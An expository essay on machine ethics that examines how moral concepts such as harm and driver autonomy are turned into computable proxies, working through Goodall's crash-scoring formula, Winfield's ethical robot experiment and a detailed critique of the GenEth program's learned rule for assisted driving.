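# Defining moral terms in software for autonomous systems: harm as collision, autonomy as driver control

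## What does it mean to turn a moral concept into something software can compute?

Machine ethics is the small branch of AI ethics research that tries to make machines behave ethically. Most AI ethics research concerns the people who build, sell and use the systems, whereas machine ethics concerns what the system itself does, such as which treatment a medical program recommends or where a driverless car steers when it cannot stop in time. In their 2019 overview, *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations, all in constrained laboratory settings. One was GenEth, a program that learns a rule from example judgments.

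A computer can compare numbers and check conditions, but it cannot act on the word "harm" until somebody operationalises it, which means replacing the concept with something a system can measure or compute. The measurable quantity that stands in for the concept is called a proxy. The proxy is part of a specification, the full statement of what the system is to do or aim at, including its definitions, weights and limits. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states the question behind any specification as "How do we want the system to behave?"

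People want self-driving vehicles to drive safely and smoothly, but, as the literature review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes, this requirement does not translate easily into machine language. A learner driver told to "drive safely" already knows a lot about what hurts people, while software has only what its designers wrote down or what it picked up in training.

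### From a word to a decision rule

Turning a moral concept into something software can compute is partly a measurement problem. Social scientists have worked on similar problems for decades, because concepts such as democracy and ideology can't be measured directly either. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a scheme from them for evaluating AI systems. It starts with the background concept, which is everything people understand by a word, and narrows it to an explicit definition. An instrument, such as a classifier or a scoring rule, then turns the definition into measurements. Construct validity is how well those measurements capture the concept. Keeping the definition separate from the instrument lets policymakers, users and the people affected debate the definition, even though few of them could debate scoring code. A machine that acts also needs a rule that turns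 the measurements into a choice.

To program a car not to harm people, a designer has to define harm more narrowly than everyday usage does. The everyday concept covers a broken leg, a sore neck, the terror of a near miss, and probably the wages someone loses while recovering. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the industry's standards, and two that could apply to the same car differ in what they cover. ISO 26262, which applies to road vehicles generally, limits harm to physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, instead uses "loss", which also includes harm to property, animals and the environment.

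Next comes the quantity. No sensor detects an injury that has not happened yet, so the software has to predict. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a deliberately primitive formula for scoring a possible path:

*f*(*X*) = Σ *s*(*x*) · P(*x* | *X*)

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, *x* is a single outcome, P(*x* | *X*) is the probability of that outcome if the car takes the path, and *s*(*x*) is a score for its severity. The rule is to take the path with the lowest total. Goodall regards the outcomes and probabilities as the most technically complex part of the calculation and the severity score as the "most morally difficult".

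Goodall applies this to a scene adapted from Gary Marcus. A car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can veer off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past. Goodall supplies no scores, so these figures are invented: 100 points for each vehicle in a severe crash, 40 for each vehicle in a moderate one, and an 80% chance that the bus fails to return to its lane.

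| Path | What may happen | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Veer off the bridge | One vehicle in a severe crash, for certain | 100 |
| Hit the bus head-on | Two vehicles in a moderate crash, for certain | 2 × 40 = 80 |
| Squeeze past | 80% chance of two vehicles in a severe crash | 0.8 × 200 = 160 |

The car hits the bus. That may well be the right answer, but quite a lot had to go right to reach it.

### Four ways to get it wrong

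An omission occurs when the definition leaves out part of the concept. The scores in the table count vehicles rather than the people who could be harmed. Goodall asks whether it should matter if the bus is empty or has three passengers, and whether they are adults or children. The scores cannot reflect these differences, so a full bus and an empty one both score 80.

A sensor error gives the software wrong inputs without changing the definition. Suppose the cameras misjudge how far the bus has drifted, and the software puts the chance of a collision in the gap at 35% when it is really 80%. Squeezing past now scores 70, and the car takes the worst of the three paths. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) describes a robot vacuum cleaner with a moral module that mistakes a pet turtle for a pest. The turtle would be harmed even if the cleaner's rule about pets were flawless. Koopman and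 Widen raise the more worrying possibility that, if too few people in the training data wear yellow, the system may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person.

Weighting errors are harder to spot, because nothing is missing or malfunctioning. If the score for a moderate crash rises from 40 to 60, the head-on collision scores 120, so the car drives off the bridge. The score is a moral judgment about how much worse a severe crash is than a moderate one, even though it looks technical. Weighting errors also occur between goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that representing a norm in a system does not guarantee compliance, since the system may give another goal priority. For example, a car with a good measure of harm will still drive dangerously if it gives punctuality too much weight.

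That leaves the combination error, where the rule combines sound quantities badly. Suppose the chance of a collision in the gap really is 35%. Goodall's formula then favours squeezing past, with a score of 70. A rule based only on the worst outcome of each path would choose the head-on collision, because its worst case is 80 and the worst case in the gap is 200. Both rules use the same definition, readings and weights, but they differ in whether they allow risking other people's lives for a better average. A programmer who writes a sum has chosen to allow it, perhaps without noticing.

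*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts faulty reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's behaviour, into three kinds. Misweighting gives the right quantities the wrong weights. An "ontological" fault captures the concept through a different quantity, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A fault of scope measures the right thing in too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets. The last two are closest to omissions. The list leaves out sensor error because it classifies only formulas. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers both, separating insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance. The distinction matters because the two need different repairs, and a better camera can't fix a formula that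 counts vehicles but not their passengers.

Every proxy differs from its concept somewhere, but not every difference is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a mismatch between the specified criterion and the intended one is a consequential defect only if optimising the specified criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. On the bridge, a moderate crash could score 49 instead of 40 and the car would do the same thing. The paper also warns against blaming the objective for every failure, since the fault may lie in learning, in execution or in some interaction between them. Investigators will often find the cause hard to determine, because the wreckage can look the same whether the car misperceived the bus or misjudged how serious the harm would be.

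### Asimov's First Law, and a robot with a hole to avoid

The best-known attempt to write down "do not harm people" is fictional. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Goodall reads it literally, as a computer would. The car may not brake hard, even to avoid a collision, because sudden braking gives the occupants whiplash, which is harm. It might never leave the driveway, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring somebody. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, argues that the inaction clause might require a household robot to leave home and roam the world preventing harm to strangers.

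In the braking case, the law fails because it has no way to weigh one harm against another. The definition of harm is right to include whiplash, as any sensible definition would. But the law bans all harm absolutely, so it treats a sore neck the same as a death. Its second clause also forbids the car from letting a crash injure the occupants through inaction, which leaves the car with no permitted action.

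Giving harms numerical scores would fix that, because a sore neck could score lower than a crash. Goodall considers the obvious source for these scores, the insurance industry's damage estimates in dollars, and finds that a car minimising cost would hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without. Many people would call that unfair to the rider who took precautions.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a physical robot that scores the danger of each possible move and uses the scores to choose one. In the paper's worked example, a robot and a human are both near a hole in the ground. The danger score is 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The robot has four possible moves, and three of them leave the human at 10. The fourth puts the robot in her path, where it may bump into her, and brings both scores to 4. If the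 human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses the move that is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human, so here it blocks her way. The same rule would send the robot into the hole to lower her score by a single point, because her score always takes precedence over its own.

In the laboratory, the software treated a 60 by 60 cm patch of floor as the hole, and a second small wheeled robot played the human. An external tracking system supplied every robot's position, so the first robot had little perception to do itself. Twice a second, the software simulated the next ten seconds for up to about 30 possible moves. When one stand-in human headed for the hole, the robot intercepted it in every run.

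Over 33 runs with two stand-ins, the robot saved at least one about 58% of the time and both only 9% of the time. In one run that Winfield and colleagues describe in detail, the program gave neither priority, so the robot steered for both and reached neither. They attribute the successes to noise, because slight differences in starting position or timing meant that the robot sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first. This is a pure combination error. The robot had a clear definition of harm and excellent readings, but its rule could not break a tie.

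Winfield and colleagues reduced "harm" to "entering a rectangle", and they understandably do not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, asks how a robot could even recognise harm, and observes that rules like Asimov's deal mainly with short-term physical safety and leave out injuries that develop later, psychological trauma and emotional upset. None of these could happen to a wheeled robot in an arena, so the proxy could work there without covering them.

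Whether such a machine should be called "ethical" depends partly on Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do when principles conflict, though Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Winfield, Michael and colleagues think the laboratory robots are arguably explicit agents, while Sharkey considers them closer to implicit ones. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts that "machine ethics" is a consistent notion, since weak versions require too little of an ethical agent and strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. The dispute changes little for the problem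 of definition, because someone has to choose the proxy that either kind of agent uses for a moral concept.

### Agreement up to now

Another of Moor's examples, which he calls the Goodman agent, is a program with the millennium bug. Its programmers stored each year as two digits and treated the smaller number as the earlier date. A tester could have checked every pair of twentieth-century dates without finding a fault, because the smaller number always belonged to the earlier date. When the year 2000 arrived, the unchanged program stored it as 00 and placed it before 1999.

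*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed encoding of values will misfit the new situations that advanced AI systems create by their own operation. The Goodman agent supports a weaker conclusion. Many fixed proxies, such as a cash machine's count of banknotes, work for as long as anyone needs them, but designers cannot tell from a clean record alone whether theirs is one of these. A proxy can agree with its concept in every case they considered and disagree in the next one. For example, if designers measure harm by damage to vehicles, and every test scene with injuries also has vehicle damage, the measure will look perfect in testing but fail when the car injures a pedestrian without being damaged.

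## How did the GenEth driving example define harm and autonomy?

The GenEth program learns its rule from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrate the program on a car that can take over from its driver. The question is whether the car should take control when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

The approach builds on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind us unless another duty outweighs them. As Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, defenders of this theory have not given a rule for settling conflicts between duties. They hold that it is obvious in a particular case which duty should win. GenEth infers the missing rule from the obvious cases, using only those on which ethicists agree. Anderson and Anderson think machines should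 not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

### Scoring the six cases

In GenEth, a feature is a morally relevant aspect of an action, scored as an integer. A positive score means that the feature is present and a negative score that it is absent. Each feature comes with a duty to maximise or minimise it. The driving example has five features, all to maximise:

1. prevention of collision
2. keeping to the lane
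3. respect for the driver's autonomy
4. obeying the speed limit
5. prevention of imminent harm to persons

GenEth represents an action only as a list of five scores, so it leaves out anything morally relevant about the action that doesn't affect those scores.

A case compares two actions. For each duty, GenEth takes the score of the action the ethicist prefers and subtracts the score of the other action to get a differential. Suppose the driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The scores are (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) for taking control and (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) for leaving the driver in control. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the case becomes (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), meaning that the preferred action scores two points higher on lane-keeping and two points lower on autonomy.

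These are all six cases, with the scores in the order of the list above:

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An object is ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
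| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. A bale of hay is ahead and a vehicle is close behind; the driver, who is alone and cannot change lanes, starts to brake | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
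| 6. A person is ahead; the driver cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

### What counts as harm, and what counts as autonomy

When Anderson and Anderson put their rule into plain English, they describe collisions as "damage to vehicles", so "prevention of collision" doesn't cover hitting a pedestrian. The scores match this description. In the last case, the car is about to run somebody over, and both actions score 0 on collision.

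Only the fifth feature, therefore, covers injury to people. Saving the pedestrian scores +1 and failing to save them scores −1. In the hay-bale case, where the vehicle behind may run into the driver's car, the scores are +2 and −2. Taken literally, these scores make being struck from behind a worse imminent harm than being run over. Hardly anyone believes that, and presumably Anderson and Anderson don't either. They explain only that the hay-bale case needed a wider range of scores.

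The oddity has something to do with how GenEth builds its scales, which have no unit of harm. Each scale initially runs from −1 to 1. When two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth requires the ethicist to add a feature or widen a range, since the same action cannot be right in one case and wrong in the other. A score of 2 means "more than 1, in this set of examples", not twice as many injuries. But no contradiction forced the 2 for harm in the hay-bale case, since scores of +1 and −1 would have been compatible with all the other verdicts.

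The word "imminent" also narrows what counts as harm. A driver far over the speed limit scores 0 on harm whether or not the car steps in, so only the speed-limit feature accounts for any danger the speeding creates. On the trip to hospital, letting the driver speed scores +1 on preventing harm. That score can only refer to the passenger, and no score covers the people the car might hit on the way.

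Autonomy is simpler. In all six cases, it is +1 when the driver keeps control and −1 when the car takes over. The feature measures only whether the driver is operating the vehicle, so a driver who is about to kill someone gets the same score as one steering competently round an obstacle.

All these numbers came from an ethicist, not a sensor. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, reviewed GenEth alongside several other systems and found that their case studies either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or relied on an "oracle" to supply information in the right form. They also observed that nobody understands well what makes a suitable ethical feature. A later project automated the scoring for a robot that helps elderly people. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven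 Agent*, describe a decision tree that produces the duty scores for each action from yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medication. The project's ethicist provided the examples used to train the tree, so the scores still depend on that person's judgment.

### Learning a rule from the cases

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples. The ethicist's verdicts are the positive examples. For each one, the program makes a negative example by swapping the two actions, which reverses the sign of every differential. If taking control is right in some situation, a rule that ranks leaving the driver in control higher there must be wrong.

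The rule has this form:

*p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) ← (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ)

Here *p*(*a*₁, *a*₂) means that action *a*₁ is preferable to action *a*₂, Δ*d* is the differential on a duty, and each *v* is the lower bound on a differential. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each bracket is a clause, and *a*₁ is preferable if the differentials meet every bound in at least one clause.

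GenEth starts with one clause whose bounds are so low that every case passes. It then raises the bounds until no rejected case passes. If that also excludes an approved case, the program adds another clause to cover it.

When the ethicist enters the first case, in which the driver moves into a clear lane, only three features are in play: collision, lane and autonomy. The approved case is (0, 0, 2) and the rejected one is (0, 0, −2). Scores run from −1 to 1, so differentials run from −2 to 2, and the starting bounds are (−2, −2, −2). Both versions pass. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 shuts out the rejected version and keeps the approved one, which leaves this rule:

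Δautonomy ≥ −1

The program could have required a differential of exactly 2. It stops at −1 because it searches for the most general rule that fits, one that also applies to situations nobody has entered.

The weaving driver breaks this rule. The approved case is (0, 2, −2) and the rejected one is (0, −2, 2), so a rule that looks only at autonomy gets both wrong. GenEth goes back to bounds of −2 and starts again with both cases. Raising the lane and autonomy bounds to −1 shuts out both rejected versions, but it shuts out the approved weaving case as well. The program therefore adds a second clause and raises its lane bound to 1, just above the 0 in the rejected version of the first case. The rule is now:

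(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The hospital trip adds the last two features but changes nothing in the rule, which already gives the right answer. The hay-bale case does require a change, and GenEth ends up with three clauses:

Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −3), or Δcollision ≥ 1

After four of its six cases, GenEth had a rule that fitted every judgment the ethicist had given so far but would have let the driver hit the pedestrian. Compared with taking over, leaving the driver in control has differentials of (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), which satisfy the middle clause because −2 is above −3. Taking over satisfies no clause, not even the collision clause, because running somebody over scores 0 on collision.

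The ethicist then entered the pedestrian case, and the finished rule handles it correctly. The program is meant to work this way, and Anderson and Anderson say that more cases are likely to refine the rule further. But GenEth could not have found this fault by itself, because it only suggests what type of case might be useful next, and a person still has to think of the scene and score it.

### The five clauses

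After all six cases, one action is preferable to another if it meets any of these clauses:

| Clause | In symbols | In words | Cases that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | It does better at staying in lane | 2 |
| 2 | Δcollision ≥ 1 | It does better at preventing collisions | 4 |
| 3 | Δharm ≥ 1 | It does better at preventing imminent harm to persons | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Δspeed ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | It does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most one point worse on harm | 5 |
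| 5 | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δspeed ≥ −1 and Δharm ≥ −1 | It is at most one point worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm | 1 |

The rule works as its makers promise, since every approved case meets at least one clause and no rejected case meets any. (The paper's list of which case meets which clause has the last two reversed.) Unlike most learned systems, the rule also lets a user trace a decision back to a clause, and from there to the case and the ethicist behind it. That is why anyone can find the pedestrian's 0 on collision.

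The strange harm scores matter less than they seem to, because every bound on harm is 1 or −1. A differential of 2 passes just as a differential of 4 does, so the car takes over in the pedestrian case as well as the hay bale case. Giving the pedestrian the higher scores might even have made the rule laxer, because the rejected version of that case would then have had a harm differential of −4 instead of −2. A bound of −3 in the last clause would have been enough to exclude it.

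The six cases don't fully determine the rule, though. Only the hay-bale case supports the collision clause, and that case also meets the harm clause, so the rule would still get all six cases right without the collision clause. Nothing the ethicist said about driving required treating damage to vehicles as a sufficient reason on its own.

The cases did not require clauses either. Anderson and Anderson prefer clauses to a weighted sum partly because they had proved, in work on their earlier medical system MedEthEx, that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact. But simple weights work in the driving example: if the lane and harm differentials are doubled and added to the other three, all six approved cases come out positive. The clauses and the weighted sum disagree about other cases, such as an action that is one point better on lane-keeping and two points worse on harm, but the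 ethicist's six judgments fit both rules equally well.

### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson based their test of the program on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which compares a machine's answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists, including the one on the project, 28 multiple-choice questions about ethical dilemmas in four areas: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to press a patient who has refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists chose the same action as the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%.

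That is a respectable figure. GenEth was tested against outside experts on questions from the areas where it was supposed to work, which is more than many projects attempt. Tolmeijer et al. (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe papers that offer only a few example scenarios or report that the results look reasonable. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) lists the stock dilemmas that researchers use instead, such as "Cake or Death", in which a robot must choose between baking a cake and killing someone.

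But 17 of the 28 questions, about 60%, were the program's own training cases. The learning procedure guarantees that the rule reproduces the ethicist's verdicts on those, so they test whether other ethicists share the verdicts, which matters for a method that depends on consensus, but not whether the rule handles new cases. Only two of the 11 new questions were about driving. One had a driver mildly exceeding the speed limit, and the other was the hay bale case again, without the vehicle behind.

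The project's ethicist agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Excluding those answers lowers the agreement only slightly, to 95 out of 112, or 85%, but it weakens the claim of consensus more. Anderson and Anderson report that a majority sided with the program on every question, with full agreement on 17 and some disagreement on 11. All 17 dissenting answers came from the four outside ethicists, and no more than two of them can have dissented on any question, since three would have been a majority of the five. Six questions must therefore have had two dissents each, and five must have had one. On those six, the outside ethicists split evenly, and the project's ethicist made the majority.

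Anderson and Anderson point out that the most disputed area was refused treatment, where they would be less inclined to use a machine anyway. Tolmeijer et al. offer some support for this defence. They warn that experts in ethics can be deeply divided, which makes it hard to treat their judgments as the standard of truth, but they think that people largely agree about how to behave in ordinary situations. If machines face only ordinary decisions, the disagreements may not matter much.

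The test had no fixed pass mark. A program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match. Anderson and Anderson expect to raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. That might remove some misunderstandings, but it would also direct the ethicists towards the features GenEth already uses and make it less likely that anyone would notice a missing one. In the 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson reprinted the features, scores, rule and test results unchanged, so the pedestrian still scored 0 on collision.

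The test compares only verdicts, so a larger panel or a higher score would not have shown whether the definitions behind them were sound. None of the eight driving questions requires a choice between damaging a vehicle and injuring a person. An ethicist who thought running somebody over was far worse than being hit from behind would still have told the car to take control in both cases, which would have counted as two agreements.

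## What would that rule tell a car to do?

GenEth's rule matches the ethicist's verdict in all six training cases, so any problems must be in cases outside that set. The rule's clauses come from Anderson and Anderson, but the scenes below and their scores do not. In most of the scenes the car is already driving itself, so every action it could take gets the same score for autonomy.

Using the rule this way seems fair because Anderson and Anderson intend such a rule to sort a list of possible actions and find the best, even though this one came from choices between taking over and leaving the driver in control. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with GenEth's makers, Susan Leigh Anderson goes further and says that all of a machine's actions should fall under the learned principle, "no matter how trivial".

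### A pedestrian and a bale of hay

Suppose a car cannot stop in time and must hit either a pedestrian in its lane or a bale of hay on the verge. If the car counts only damage to vehicles as harm, hitting the bale scores −1 and hitting the pedestrian scores 0, so it hits the pedestrian. GenEth's pedestrian case also has a value of 0 for collision.

The result doesn't depend on the damage being exactly 0. Hitting a person would probably dent the bonnet, but a car that minimises damage will still hit the person as long as the bale would do more damage. The fault lies entirely in the definition, so better sensors would help the car detect the pedestrian but wouldn't change which one it hits.

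GenEth is not this crude, because it scores imminent harm to persons separately. To see how much depends on that feature, leave it out and apply the five clauses to what remains:

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hit the bale | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian minus bale | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Hitting the pedestrian meets the lane clause and the collision clause. Hitting the bale meets no clause, because even the permissive last clause allows an action to be only one point worse on lane-keeping, and hitting the bale is two points worse. The rule therefore ranks hitting the pedestrian strictly above hitting the bale.

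The result depends on the lane. If the pedestrian and the bale were side by side in the same lane, the rule would permit the car to hit either. Hitting the bale would be one point worse on collision and equal on everything else, but the last clause has no condition on collision, so it would allow hitting the bale too.

If the harm feature is restored with GenEth's scores of −1 for hitting a pedestrian and +1 for saving one, hitting the bale is two points better on harm. That meets the harm clause, so hitting the bale becomes acceptable. But hitting the pedestrian remains acceptable too, because it still meets the lane and collision clauses, and neither has any condition on harm.

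### A child in the lane

The same thing happens in a case with no hay. A child runs into the road, and the next lane is clear. Staying in lane scores +1 on lane-keeping and −2 on harm, while swerving scores −1 on lane-keeping and +2 on harm. The other scores are equal.

Under this rule, each action is preferable to the other. Staying in lane is preferable under the lane clause because it is two points better on lane-keeping, and swerving is preferable under the harm clause because it is four points better on harm.

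GenEth starts learning from a rule that makes every action preferable to every other. Anderson and Anderson describe this as all actions being equally preferable, so "preferable" has to mean something like "at least as good as", and the rule isn't quite the contradiction it looks like. Under that reading of the rule, running over the child is exactly as good as changing lanes.

In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson says that if a machine might go back and forth forever between two closely tied duties, "simply choosing either when time is up" would seem to be enough. That is sensible advice when the duties are nearly equal, and it would have helped the laboratory robot that tried to save two stand-ins and reached neither. But hitting a child is much worse than crossing a painted line, and a car that chose between them at random would hit the child half the time.

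The fault this time is in how the clauses combine. The rule includes the harm score with the right sign, but an action needs to meet only one clause, and the lane clause ignores harm. The same problem arises when a person is driving. If the driver is about to hit the child and the car could take over and swerve, leaving the driver in control meets the lane clause and taking over meets the harm clause.

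Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive relation, which sorts actions into ranked groups whose members are equally preferable. Transitive means that if one action is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Giving the car a third option shows that the driving rule fails this test:

| Action | Lane | Harm |
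|---|---|---|
| Brake, knocking the child over but barely hurting them | 1 | 0 |
| Swerve into the clear lane | −1 | 2 |
| Keep going and run the child over | 1 | −2 |

Swerving ties with both braking and keeping going. If tied options were equally preferable, braking and keeping going would tie too. They don't, because braking is two points better on harm and equal on everything else, and keeping going meets none of the rule's clauses when compared with braking.

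If a program worked down the table and switched whenever the next action was "preferable" to its current choice, it would start with braking, switch to swerving because of the harm clause, then switch to continuing ahead because of the lane clause. It would end up with the worst action in the table, even though each switch followed the rule.

### Harm that nobody scored

The rule can never strictly prefer the action with the worse harm score. Scores are whole numbers, so whenever two actions differ on harm, the less harmful one is at least one point better and meets the harm clause.

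The weighted sum with lane and harm doubled also fits the six cases, but it gives no such guarantee. It always puts actions in a consistent order, but in the scene with the pedestrian in the lane and the bale on the verge, with harm at −1 and +1, it scores hitting the pedestrian one point higher. A heavier weight on harm would fix this and still fit the six cases, so the problem is those particular weights. GenEth's rule avoids strictly preferring to hit the pedestrian here without such tuning.

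The rule often permits the more harmful action. If an action is at least two points worse on harm, the rule still approves it whenever it does better on lane-keeping or collision. Collision differentials run from −4 to 4 and lane differentials from −2 to 2, which makes 45 combinations, and the rule approves the more harmful action in 30 of them. Real traffic won't produce these combinations equally often, so this isn't a rate of bad decisions. If an action is only one point worse on harm, the last clause approves it even when everything else is equal.

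The rule can strictly prefer the action that really is worse only if the scores leave out some of the harm. GenEth's hospital trip is a likely example, because its harm scores reflect only the passenger's need for treatment, and the rule strictly prefers to let the driver speed. It would still prefer this if the route passed a school as the children were leaving.

If the ethicist counted the children and judged the danger to them to be greater, the two harm scores would swap. Taking over would then meet the harm clause and letting the driver speed would meet no clause, so the strict preference would reverse. The fault here is that the scores leave out the children, and the clauses would work if someone gave them the right numbers.

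A scale can also be too short. If −2 is the lowest harm score, hitting one person and hitting five may both get it. If they do, and there are five people in the car's lane and one in the next, the harm scores are equal and the rule ranks staying in lane and hitting the five strictly above changing lanes.

### Would more cases fix it?

Anderson and Anderson never present the rule as ready for use in cars. They say it comes from relatively few cases, doesn't cover everything an assisted driving system might do or every interaction between the behaviours it does include, and would probably be refined by more cases. Testing that defence properly means adding the child.

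The approved version of the new case is (0, −2, 0, 0, 4), in the usual order of collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm. The rejected version, (0, 2, 0, 0, −4), meets the lane clause, so that clause has to change. It exists to cover the weaving driver, whose case is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). Harm is the only duty on which the rejected child case scores lower than the weaving case, so only a bound on harm can shut out one and keep the other. GenEth looks for the most general rule that fits, and the loosest bound that works is −3:

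Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm ≥ −3

The rule no longer allows the car to run over the child to stay in its lane. It still allows the car to run over an adult pedestrian scored like the one in GenEth's case, because that differential is only −2. The repair gets weaker as the ethicist rates the child's injury more serious. If the ethicist had given the child the pedestrian's scores of −1 and +1, the new bound would have been −1 and would have protected both of them.

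The collision clause also needs a new case, since it still lets the car hit a child to spare its bumper. Suppose the ethicist adds that case too, and uses −1 and +1 for harm in both new cases. If the rest of the rule stays the same, it will no longer permit any action that is two or more points worse on harm. That is a large improvement from two extra cases, and it counts in favour of Anderson and Anderson's approach.

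But it doesn't make the ordering consistent. Suppose three actions differ only in harm, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Because the last clause allows a loss of one point, the action scored 0 ties with each of the others, but the action scored 1 ranks strictly above the one scored −1.

GenEth can also expose some omissions, but only if somebody thinks of the cases that reveal them. Suppose the ethicist has no feature for injury, enters the case of the pedestrian and the bale, and chooses to hit the bale. The ethicist then enters the same road with no pedestrian, where driving on is better than hitting the bale. The two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, so the program requires a new feature or a wider range for an existing one.

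Hardly any ethicist would hesitate over the child, so the other defence, that machines should stay out of matters on which ethicists disagree, doesn't help there. Susan Anderson herself says in the interview with Anderson and colleagues that everyone agrees causing the least harm must be a central concern of any action or policy. She adds that she and Michael Anderson had until recently opposed letting machines act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, but she now sees driverless cars as a different case because they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

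Such decisions would be hard to avoid in a driverless car anyway. Goodall (2020) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that driving at a reasonable speed carries some risk even with perfect sensing and hardware that never fails, so a fully automated vehicle must continuously decide how to allocate that risk.

### Prohibitions

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, in *Building Moral Robots* (2020), blames some failures in machine ethics on "rookie mistakes" by programmers who lack ethical expertise. One such mistake, according to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics's summary, *What is a moral machine?* (2020), is believing that a computer can learn ethical principles by analysing individual cases. GenEth learns from cases, but lack of expertise can't explain its pedestrian score, because Susan Anderson is a philosopher and the project's ethicist supplied the scores.

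Gordon's remedy is more useful here. *Building Moral Robots* recommends prohibiting certain immoral actions outright and handling the remaining problems with a mixture of ethical approaches. GenEth's rule only compares actions and prohibits nothing. A ban on any action that scores two or more points worse on harm than an available alternative would settle the child scene, even if no ethicist had thought of that case. But it would not protect a pedestrian if nobody had scored the pedestrian's injury as harm.

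Susan Anderson might resist such a ban. She rejects Asimov's laws mainly because they rank duties in a fixed order, which Ross's theory does not allow. A two-point threshold would leave some flexibility, since small harms could still be outweighed, and it is hard to think of a case in which lane-keeping should outweigh a child's life.

Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle to …*, worries that fixed rules leave a machine with no course of action when every option causes some harm, whereas GenEth's rule tends to leave it with too many. Narayanan proposes using fuzzy reasoning, in which a statement can be partly true, to decide when a car should take over. Degrees of truth could help in the case of the child, because the lane clause currently counts as much as the harm clause, however different the stakes are.

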